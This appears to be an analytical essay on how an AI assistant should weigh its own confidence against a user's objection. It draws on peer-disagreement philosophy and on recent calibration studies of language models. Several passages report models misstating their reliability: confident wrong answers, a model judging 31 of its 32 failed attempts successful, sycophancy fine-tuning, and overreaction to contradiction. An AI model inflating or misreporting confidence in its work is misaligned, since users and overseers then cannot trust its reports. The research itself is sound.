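Lam's results give limited guidance about disputes. In the example, averaging causes miscalibration only on claims where the two people agree, which an assistant deciding whether to give way can ignore. With unequal credences, such as the 0.9 and 0.3 in the previous section, averaging causes miscalibration in disputes too. Lam also assumes that both people are equally reliable, which an assistant talking to a stranger would first have to establish.

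Peers are common if equal calibration is enough to make two people peers. Someone who puts 50% on every claim in a set where half are true is perfectly calibrated, and so counts as the peer of an expert who is 90% confident each time and right 90% of the time. If the expert averages her confidence with this person's, she drops to 70% and her Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. The other person's Brier score is 0.25, so the two are not peers by that measure.

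In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn argues for measuring reliability by calibration rather than by the Brier score, because the Brier score makes it impossible for a moderate credence to be as reliable as a strong one. A process that always yields credences of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated when 60% of the claims are true, and it then scores 0.24. A perfectly calibrated process that always yields 0.9 scores 0.09.

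Dunn uses birdwatching to illustrate the problem. Someone who sees a patch of blue in a tree becomes 95% confident that it is a blue jay, and is right 95% of the time. On seeing a patch of red, the same person becomes 70% confident that it is a cardinal, and is right 70% of the time, because berries are red too. These habits score 0.0475 and 0.21, where lower is better. If the person were only 60% confident on seeing the blue patch, but a blue jay was still there 95% of the time, that habit would score 0.17, which is still better than the score for cardinals. Dunn thinks this ranking is wrong, because 70% is the best confidence to have on seeing the red patch, whereas 60% is plainly too low for the blue one.

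The underconfident assistant from the start of this section goes wrong in the same way as the altered habit. It reports 60% on answers that are right 90% of the time, which gives it a Brier score of 0.18. A calibrated user who is right 70% of the time, and says so, gets a worse score of 0.21. The Brier scores correctly rank the assistant as the better judge, but it will still give way if it puts its 60% into the formula. Dunn's argument therefore seems right about the inputs to a comparison, which need to be calibrated whatever their Brier scores. The person who always reports 50% then does no harm, because their log-odds are zero and adding them changes nothing.

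In *With All Due Respect* (2015), Levinstein argues on grounds of accuracy that people should expect to give their peers equal weight on average over many disagreements. But in a particular disagreement, someone who takes both herself and her advisor to be reliable should usually give more weight to whichever of them has the stronger opinion.

Adding log-odds fits this pattern. If the assistant's credence in A is 0.9 and the user's is 0.3, the result is 0.79, the same as a weighted average that gives the assistant's opinion 82% of the weight. If the assistant's credence is 0.7 and the user's is 0.1, the result is 0.21, which corresponds to giving the user's opinion 82% of the weight. The surer party gets more weight in each case, and the two parties' weights are equal on average across both cases.

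Levinstein's condition that both parties be reliable matters here, because the pattern gives more weight to whoever sounds more certain. Suppose the assistant in the first case is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90%. The user's 0.3 is a calibrated credence of 0.7 in B, so the two are equally good judges. The assistant should therefore end at 0.5, but its overconfidence gives it 82% of the weight. If it overstates its confidence in every dispute, this advantage won't average out.

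### Correcting confidence before the comparison

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to correct its confidence before it compares itself with the user. Roush's *Second Guessing* develops a rule for such corrections. In its example, a witness to a murder is 95% confident that the killer was John, whose face she remembers vividly. She then learns that, according to psychologists, confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. She has learned nothing new about John, but it seems she should now be less sure he did it.

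This conflicts with the principle of self-respect, which Roush takes from Christensen and which looks hard to deny. According to the principle, given that your credence in a claim is n, it should be n. Roush thinks this is ambiguous. It is true if you have no other relevant information about probabilities, because noticing that you are 95% confident is not in itself a reason to change your confidence, but false if it means that you should stay at 95% whatever you learn about your own judgement.

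Roush replaces the unrestricted version with the Principal Principle, under which your credence in a claim should match what you take its objective probability to be. The witness believes that her credence is n and that claims like this one have an objective probability of z when she believes them to degree n. Together these beliefs imply that the objective probability of John's guilt is z, so her credence should be z. Roush calls the resulting rule Re-Cal and sums it up as "change your confidence to your believed reliability". She doesn't put a number on the reliability of witnesses, but if the witness came to believe that people as sure as she is are right 70% of the time, the witness should lower her credence from 0.95 to 0.70.

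Re-Cal can raise or lower confidence. The size of the correction depends on the gap between someone's confidence and how reliable they believe they are, so nothing changes for someone who already believes they are calibrated. This is why Roush thinks that admitting the fallibility of science gives no support to creationists who demand equal time in schools, since a small chance of error doesn't make every view equally likely. Similarly, an assistant shouldn't concede a particular dispute just because it sometimes makes mistakes, but needs some idea of how often it makes them.

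The overconfident assistant corrects its confidence before applying the disagreement formula. It reports 90% confidence but finds that its answers at that level are right 80% of the time, so it lowers its confidence to 80%. It then accounts for disagreement from a user who is right 70% of the time, which gives the correct result of 63%. The underconfident assistant raises its confidence from 60% to 90%, ends at 79% after applying the formula, and keeps its answer.

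Conciliating before correcting for overconfidence can fail. Suppose the assistant is overconfident only at 90%, and its answers at around 80% are right about 80% of the time. If it starts at 90% and conciliates first, its confidence drops to 79%, and it finds nothing to correct in its record for answers at that level. But that record consists of answers that began near 80%, not answers that began at 90% and were lowered after a user objected.

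Roush makes a related point in reply to the worry that Re-Cal leads to endless self-doubt. After moving from 0.9 to 0.8, the assistant seemingly must ask how reliable it is at 0.8, and then perhaps correct itself again. She answers that the relevant record now contains only the cases that started at 0.9 and moved to 0.8. If the assistant always makes the same correction, these are the answers it has already looked at, 80% of which were right, so it can stop. More generally, she thinks people should use the most specific class of cases that they have reason to think relevant and have data on, and that the data usually run out after one or two steps.

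Her advice about specific classes matters for the assistant because a record that is calibrated overall can be miscalibrated on each topic. Suppose the assistant's answers at 90% confidence are right 98% of the time for famous rivers and 82% of the time for local streams, with equal numbers of each. Applying Re-Cal to the whole record would leave the 90% unchanged. In a dispute about a stream with a resident who is right 90% of the time, the assistant would then conclude that both are equally likely to be right. Using the 82% figure for streams, its chance of being right is 0.34, so it should give way.

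The most specific class would often be past answers that users challenged. The assistant could take the final figure directly from that record, without the formula, but specific classes are small. The discriminating model above gave 1,000 answers, and only 50 were challenged and had a stated confidence of 70%. Of these, 28% were right, but with so few cases the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 40%. Dividing them further by topic or type of user would leave very few cases in each group.

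Roush doesn't think Re-Cal alone can settle a disagreement between peers. In the restaurant case, each friend is 90% confident of a different figure, and each believes they are equally reliable and that each is more than 50% likely to be right. Taken literally, this makes two incompatible figures both more than 50% likely, which is a contradiction. The rule therefore gives no answer until the friends learn something more, for example that one of them made a slip. If they have reason to think each is right half the time in such cases, each should be 50% confident of their own figure. The disagreement formula avoids the contradiction because p and u describe the two parties before they compare answers. But it then needs an assumption about how their errors are related, which is the kind of information Roush says is missing.

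She also argues that one friend can't break the tie by pointing out that she still has her original reasons. Her credence already reflected those reasons, so using them again would count them twice. Similarly, an assistant that has lowered its confidence in A from 90% to 80% and then to 63% should not raise it again because its case for A still looks good, unless it has noticed something new.

Under Re-Cal, people set their confidence to the reliability they believe they have, which may differ from their actual reliability. Roush expects the rule to help only if those beliefs are sound. If they aren't, it can do harm. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, but its developers tested it on unusually hard questions and found that it was right 60% of the time. If it accepts their figure, it will lower its confidence from 0.9 to 0.6. When a user who is right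 70% of the time disagrees, it will then compute a 0.39 probability that its own answer is right and abandon an answer it would rightly have kept without the correction.

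## How well language models judge their own reliability

In the river case, the assistant's 90% confidence was an assumption. Developers of a real assistant have to estimate its confidence, and the result depends on the method they choose. The experiments on this involve no user who objects, so they measure an assistant's confidence before any dispute.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

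A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Developers can read the model's confidence from these output probabilities. If the model must answer the river question with a single letter, they take the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to sum to 1. If "A" has probability 0.72 and "B" has 0.08, the confidence in A is 0.90.

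The probability a model assigns to its answer is a less useful measure of confidence when the model answers in its own words, because the probability then depends on the wording. "River A" and "A is longer" are the same answer, but each gets only part of the probability. Reasoning before the answer also distorts the measure. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written that the answer should therefore be C, it will almost certainly write C next, even if the reasoning was poor. Some companies also don't release these probabilities, and Michael and colleagues could not get usable ones for DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

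The simplest alternative is verbalized confidence, where the developer asks the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model and applies to the answer as a whole. However, models tend to use only a few numbers, most of them high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per maths question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, and confidence in the wrong answers also clustered at high values. The stated confidence may also depend on how the developer words the request.

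Michael and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-4o and two Llama models. The calibration errors were similar, though verbalized confidence was often slightly better calibrated. Output probabilities were usually higher than verbalized confidence. However, the models reasoned before answering, which biases the output probabilities in the way just described.

Developers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If the model says A in 18 of 20 attempts, they put its confidence in A at 90%. This doesn't rely on the model's ability to describe its own uncertainty, but it takes twenty times as much computation as asking once, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

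Agreement between answers is most misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time. If it learned a wrong length for river B, it may answer A in all 20 attempts, and the method will report 100% confidence. The TruthfulQA question set invites such mistakes because common misconceptions point to wrong answers. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) found that one very small model was right 22% of the time on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, when random guessing would have given about 26%.

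### How stated confidence compares with accuracy

Most recent measurements use verbalized confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions involve spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole and turns the mug over. A quarter require precise arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest ask for practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that it was right.

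Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better, at 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. These five had reasonable accuracy, but high confidence in their wrong answers worsened their scores. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person's score is weak evidence for comparing models with people.

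The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates, but accuracy alone does not explain the best results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions, and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was better, so its confidence carried some information about which answers were right. However, a model could get much of this benefit just by detecting that a question about a kiosk is unanswerable, an ability that would help less in a dispute over one particular answer.

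Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence better than overconfidence in most uses. This is less clear in disputes, because an underconfident assistant gives up some correct answers when a user disagrees.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after registering their main analyses. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but all except the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

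The difference might have come from the subject matter, so Michael and colleagues built a test that varies only the difficulty. It gives a model a person's sex and minimum age, and asks it to guess the person's age at death and state how likely the guess is to be within a given number of years of the truth. The actual probability comes from American life tables. When guesses had to be within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When guesses had to be within 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

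If a model's confidence falls less than its accuracy as questions get harder, the model will tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy.

The models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this test than ordinary chat models:

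| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that the guess was right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

A model that made good guesses but gave the same confidence however hard the question was would score about 1 in the last row. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The two groups guessed almost equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage came from better estimates of how good their guesses were. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because the chat group also includes older and smaller models. ConfidenceBench offers a cleaner comparison because it tested GPT-5 at several levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort, so more reasoning seems to help only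 up to a point.

The hard-easy effect is likely to inflate an assistant's confidence most in the disputes where it should be most ready to give way. This is because its mistakes are concentrated on hard questions, and informed users object mostly to mistakes.

### An audit of newer models

GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, shows how large the gap can be. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave it and five other leading models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Answering required searching the folder with software tools and combining facts from several files. Each model attempted every question six times, three with only the relevant files in the folder and three with many irrelevant files added, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

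When given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. With the full folder, its answers at 90% or above had an average confidence of 98.4%, and 81.4% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. With the relevant files, its answers at 90% or above had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% were right. With the full folder, the average was 93.5%, and 88.9% were right. But when its stated confidence was between 80% and 89%, only 30 of 46 answers were right.

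Suppose that a user who is right 85% of the time disputes one of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. If we round its confidence to 98% and its accuracy to 82%, the disagreement formula gives:

- from stated confidence: 3.89 − 1.73 = 2.16, a credence of 0.90
- from actual accuracy: 1.52 − 1.73 = −0.22, a credence of 0.45

The assistant would insist on its answer when it should lean slightly towards the user's. The formula is a simplification because it assumes independent errors and only two possible answers. The audit's questions had many, so both parties could be wrong. If their wrong answers never coincided, the correct credence in the assistant's answer would be 0.41, with a 9% chance that neither was right.

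The size of the gap is also uncertain. Sánchez is a single author at a company, and 41 questions are few even with repeated attempts. His automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, for example when a model wrote "$8.4M" and the answer key had "$8.4 million". A more lenient check changed 46 answers across the six models from wrong to right. If GPT-5.6 Sol's real accuracy was 90%, its credence in the dispute should be 0.61, and it would be correct to keep its answer. So the audit can't establish which party the formula should favour. It gives better evidence that 0.90 is too high, because 0.90 could be right only if nearly all of the model's apparent mistakes were grader errors.

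Sánchez also gave most of the models a simple quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on it, with an average confidence of 97.9% and an accuracy of 97.1%. Its stated confidence was nearly the same on the documents, where it was badly overconfident. Fable 5 was equally accurate on the quiz, but its confidence averaged only 89.3%.

### Predicting success before starting

The figures so far describe confidence in a finished answer, but an assistant may also have to say whether it can do a task at all, for instance when a user doubts it. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested this in *Blind Spots* with tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as repairing software or configuring a server. Three models read each task description and estimated their chance of success before starting. To measure the actual chance, the researchers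 ran each model on each task 32 times. They used two sets of tasks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Overconfidence in the table is average predicted success minus average actual success, in percentage points.

| Model | Success on TBLite | Overconfidence | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
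| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

All three models predicted less success on the harder set, but they didn't lower their predictions enough, so the hard-easy effect appears here too. The weakest model was also the most overconfident. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Language models do not always judge their work more accurately after seeing it finished. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and solved it once in 32 attempts, so its prediction was too high but rightly pessimistic. When it reviewed those attempts afterwards, it judged 31 of them successful. This is a single example, but Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B were also generally worse than GLM-5.2 at picking a successful attempt out of a pool.

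### How later training can damage calibration

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, rewards calibration. Its objective is a proper scoring rule applied to the next token, so the model scores best by giving each token its true probability. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, has other objectives. One common method rewards responses that people prefer. Michael and colleagues note that if people prefer confident responses, the model may learn to sound surer than it should.

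The best-known example, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. The two matched closely in the pre-trained model and noticeably less well after post-training. The result is old and concerns output probabilities, and training methods have since changed, so it doesn't show how well calibrated a current assistant is.

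Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also worsen its calibration, because the training doesn't penalise confidence in wrong answers. Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way on maths problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, but its ECE worsened from 0.25 to 0.40. Its AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.50, so its confidence no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also saw calibration worsen on new kinds of question after such training, though it improved slightly on maths.

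Training a model to agree with users might harm its calibration even more. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. During training, the model gained a point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and lost one for contradicting it, with a bonus of up to half a point for confident language. Sahoo then used 1,000 exam questions to compare this model with the original and with a version trained on correct answers to trivia questions.

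Calibration barely changed, despite the paper's title. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the version trained on trivia and 0.103 for the sycophantic one. A difference as large as that between the original and sycophantic models would often arise by chance (p = 0.38). After Sahoo applied a statistical correction to each model's confidence, the sycophantic model's ECE was 0.042, slightly above the trivia version's 0.037 but below the original's 0.060, which hardly suggests lasting damage.

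The experiment can't rule out a larger effect. Its training was brief, and in an informal check beforehand the model corrected the planted answer in two of three samples, so it may have resisted the pressure. Sahoo also measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters, but the bonus was for confident wording, so the effect on verbalized confidence could have been greater.

### Rescaling confidence after training

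The easiest fix is to correct a model's confidence figures without changing the model, as Roush's rule recommends. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, T. Developers collect questions with known answers and record the model's confidence in each reply. They then divide the log-odds of each confidence figure by T and convert the results back to probabilities, choosing the T that gives the lowest calibration error. A T above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away.

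GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% has log-odds of 3.89, and 82% has log-odds of 1.52, so T must be about 2.6 to turn the first into the second. The model would then start the dispute at the right figure and end at 0.45.

On the chart quiz, however, the same T would reduce the model's confidence to about 82%, although 97% of its answers were right. In a dispute with the same user, the model would then give way when it should keep its answer with a credence of 0.86.

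Shen found differences of this kind in 11 small models when he corrected their confidence separately on school science questions and on TruthfulQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best T was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A stated confidence of 90% stays close to 90% at the first value but falls to 56% at the second. An assistant can't tell which value to use unless it knows which kind of question it is facing.

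Temperature scaling can't move a confidence estimate across 50%, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number, T, doesn't change their sign. This matters for a model that is always more than 50% confident but usually wrong. Gemma3-1B was right on 25.5% of the science questions, and its ECE was 0.687. The best T reduced that only to 0.262. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, reduced it to 0.030 because the added number can shift estimates below 50%.

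Both methods left the AUROC unchanged in Shen's study, just as relabelling did for the invented record earlier, and it never exceeded 0.66. Gemma3-12B was right on 89% of the science questions but had an AUROC of 0.51, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying the 11% it got wrong. The larger models in ConfidenceBench may well do better than these small ones. But if a model's confidence contains so little information, rescaling can only make that confidence reflect how often the model is right overall.

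### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can instead train the model to state better numbers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many questions, an automatic checker grades each attempt, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward can depend on both the answer and the confidence stated with it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use this one, where c is the stated confidence:

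- right answer: 2c − c²
- wrong answer: −c²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals p, the probability that its answer is right, so the model does best by stating the true probability. An answer that is 70% likely to be right gets 0.49 on average if the model says 70%, and 0.40 if it says 100%. The highest average reward, p², rises with accuracy, so the reward favors accurate answers as well as calibrated ones. If only calibration counted, the model could get full marks by giving wrong answers on purpose and stating 0% confidence.

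Guo and colleagues' training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that always stated 35.8% confidence would have scored 0.23, so the trained model had learned more than its average accuracy. They also examined the model's internal states and concluded that the original model already contained a weak signal of whether it was right, and that training made this signal clearer in its stated confidence.

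### Does the improvement carry over?

Developers can train an assistant on only some of the kinds of question it will get. To test how well the improvement carries over to other kinds, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths, then gave it eight sets of maths questions and eight of other kinds, mostly general knowledge and reading. They compared several published methods, including Rewarding Doubt and RLCR. Rewarding Doubt first trains the model to answer correctly, then freezes its reasoning and trains only its confidence. RLCR trains answers and confidence together, with the same reward that Guo and colleagues used.

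| Training | ECE, maths | ECE, other questions | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

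Rewarding Doubt roughly halved the calibration error of the model it started from on both maths and other questions, so the improvement carried over. But an average gap of 24 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still enough to change the outcome of many disputes.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the remaining error to the model's confidence prior, meaning the confidence levels it tends to give before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the outputs the model tries. A model that gives 95% almost every time will rarely try 40%, even on questions where 40% would get a higher reward, so it has little chance to learn when to use the lower figure. They prove that the pressure to change a particular confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it. After RLCR training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths questions than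 on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The average target is still 60%, but right and wrong answers now have different targets. CalibSFT also balances the examples so that each target value appears equally often, and it trains the model's reasoning only on the right answers.

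CalibSFT alone reduced the ECE on other questions from 0.47 to 0.25, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less overconfident but slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Adding reinforcement learning improved both measures (last two rows of the table).

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, asks for confidence both before and after reasoning. It rewards the earlier figure for matching the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the later one for matching whether this particular answer is right. They also trained on maths, and these are the results for the later figure from their model with 30 billion parameters:

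| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The model was 1.6 percentage points less accurate on maths than one rewarded for correct answers alone, which seems a small loss. The targets also appear to matter. When Finlay and colleagues swapped them, so that each figure received the other's target, the expected calibration error on GPQA was 0.143 instead of 0.025.

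A smaller model with 7 billion parameters had more mixed results. On GPQA its ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093, but its AUROC stayed at 0.58. It had become less confident about science questions in general, but was still only slightly better than chance at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

The SimpleQA results are the most worrying. The larger model answered only about 5% of these questions correctly, and even after training its confidence was off by an average of 40 percentage points. An assistant is likely to meet users who know more than it does about this kind of question, such as the name of a local official or the length of a minor river. If it is still far too confident on such questions, it will overrule users who know the answer.

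### Do models act on their confidence?

A well-calibrated confidence estimate is of little use if it doesn't affect what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect by letting models decline to answer. The work, mainly from Google DeepMind, used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and one model each from DeepSeek and Qwen.

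In one experiment, models first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to decline. Each model's confidence was measured from its output probabilities, after temperature scaling on a separate set of questions, and the model also gave a verbal rating. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

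The models tended to abstain on the questions where their confidence had been low, as if they were comparing it with a threshold. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as the other factors Kumaran and colleagues considered, such as how easy relevant information was to find. When they told the models to abstain below a particular level of confidence, and varied that level, the models' abstentions changed accordingly.

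Such correlations could arise if something else caused both low confidence and abstention, so Kumaran and colleagues tested for causation by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, and took the average difference as a direction representing confidence. Adding this direction to the model's activity on other questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more.

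This is good evidence that confidence affects behaviour, but the direction may also represent a readiness to answer, because Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. A further analysis attributed most of the effect to a shift in confidence between the answers and the abstain option, but confidence in the abstain option is very close to a decision to abstain.

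Kumaran and colleagues found that the verbal ratings helped to predict abstention even after they controlled for the output probabilities, although the ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also found that the models' internal activity held more information about confidence than either measure. So the figure that developers record is only part of what guides the model. Temperature scaling changes that figure after the model has produced it, but doesn't change the internal activity. An assistant could therefore report a corrected 82% and still defend its answer as stubbornly as it did at 98%, unless its developers also make it act on the corrected number.

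## What a user's challenge does to a model's confidence

In the river case, the assistant starts at 90% confidence in A, and an objection from a user who is right 70% of the time should lower this to 79%. But when a real model is asked how confident it is after the objection, the objection is already part of the text it is working from, so its confidence may already have moved by more or less than the formula requires.

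### An experiment with hidden answers

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared this reaction with Bayes' rule. A model first answered a two-option question, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers took its confidence from its output probabilities, after temperature scaling on 40,000 separate questions. In a second turn, the prompt introduced another language model as an adviser and gave its accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no opinion, and the model then chose its final answer.

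The researchers invented the adviser, so they could give it any accuracy and any opinion. They also varied whether the second prompt showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". When the answer was hidden, the model had no record of it, but the researchers still knew the answer and the model's confidence in it. This experiment couldn't be run on people because they would remember their first answer.

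The experiment compared the model with an ideal observer that starts from the model's initial confidence and accepts the adviser's stated accuracy as correct. When the adviser disagrees, the observer updates its confidence using the disagreement formula, with the stated accuracy as u. Because the prompt gives the adviser's accuracy, the model does not have to judge how reliable the adviser is, which is the hardest part of a real dispute.

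Most of the results concern Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google that answered about three quarters of the questions correctly. Averaged over all kinds of advice, it changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. The model never changed an answer it could see if the adviser agreed or gave no opinion. Seeing its answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about latitudes.

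Kumaran and colleagues ran three further tests to find out why. To test whether the model was just copying whatever answer it saw, they had it pick the even number out of two and then showed it a wrong answer labelled as its own. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, which rules out copying. To test whether text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training, they used invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt, but the effect was about as large as before. It disappeared only when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. The change rates were then 33.2% with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden, so the model seems to stick to answers because they are labelled as its own.

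The 85% rate of switching when the adviser disagreed doesn't by itself show an overreaction, because some of the advisers were 90% or 100% accurate. It is more telling to ask how confident the model had to be before it usually kept its answer. An ideal observer switches when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched far more readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma mostly switched below |
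|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy does no better than chance, so its opinion should have no effect. When such an adviser disagreed, Gemma still gave up most of the answers in which it had less than 77% confidence. In the river case, with 90% confidence in A and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, Gemma would usually have switched to B when it should have kept A.

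Averaged over all accuracies, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's when the adviser disagreed, but rose only 1.10 times as far when the adviser agreed. Gemma therefore overweighted opposing advice rather than advice in general. With the answer shown, the ratio for opposing advice was 2.0, after correcting for the boost from seeing it. These averages are less informative than the switching points, because a small change in confidence produces a large ratio when the ideal change is close to zero.

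The prompt also described the adviser as trained on the same data as the model. If the model inferred from this that their errors overlapped, that would have been a reason to give a less reliable adviser even less weight.

### Too sure until someone objects

Attachment to its own answer makes a model too confident, and overreaction to contradiction makes it too doubtful. Kumaran and colleagues measured the net effect as the average difference between a model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's. Positive numbers mean overconfidence:

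| Adviser | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| No opinion | Shown | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Disagrees | Shown | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

The rows marked "Shown" are the relevant ones for ordinary conversation, where the first answer is visible. GPT-4o is too sure of its answer when nobody objects and not sure enough when somebody does. In those rows, it changed its answer in 0.7% of trials when the adviser gave no opinion and in 83.8% when the adviser disagreed.

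In Gemma 3 27B, the two biases almost cancel on average when the adviser disagrees, but the model could still be too confident in some disputes and not confident enough in others.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also switched less often when it saw its own answer (18.1%, against 42.6% when it didn't), but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence because they couldn't obtain its output probabilities. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. In Gemma 3 12B, the pattern held across subjects. A statistical model fitted to its behaviour on four-option factual questions also predicted how it behaved on maths questions.

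Kumaran and colleagues have since published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but the models it tested are now old. Later work has tested parts of its account on newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) places the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asks the model how likely that answer is to be right. Models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own turn.

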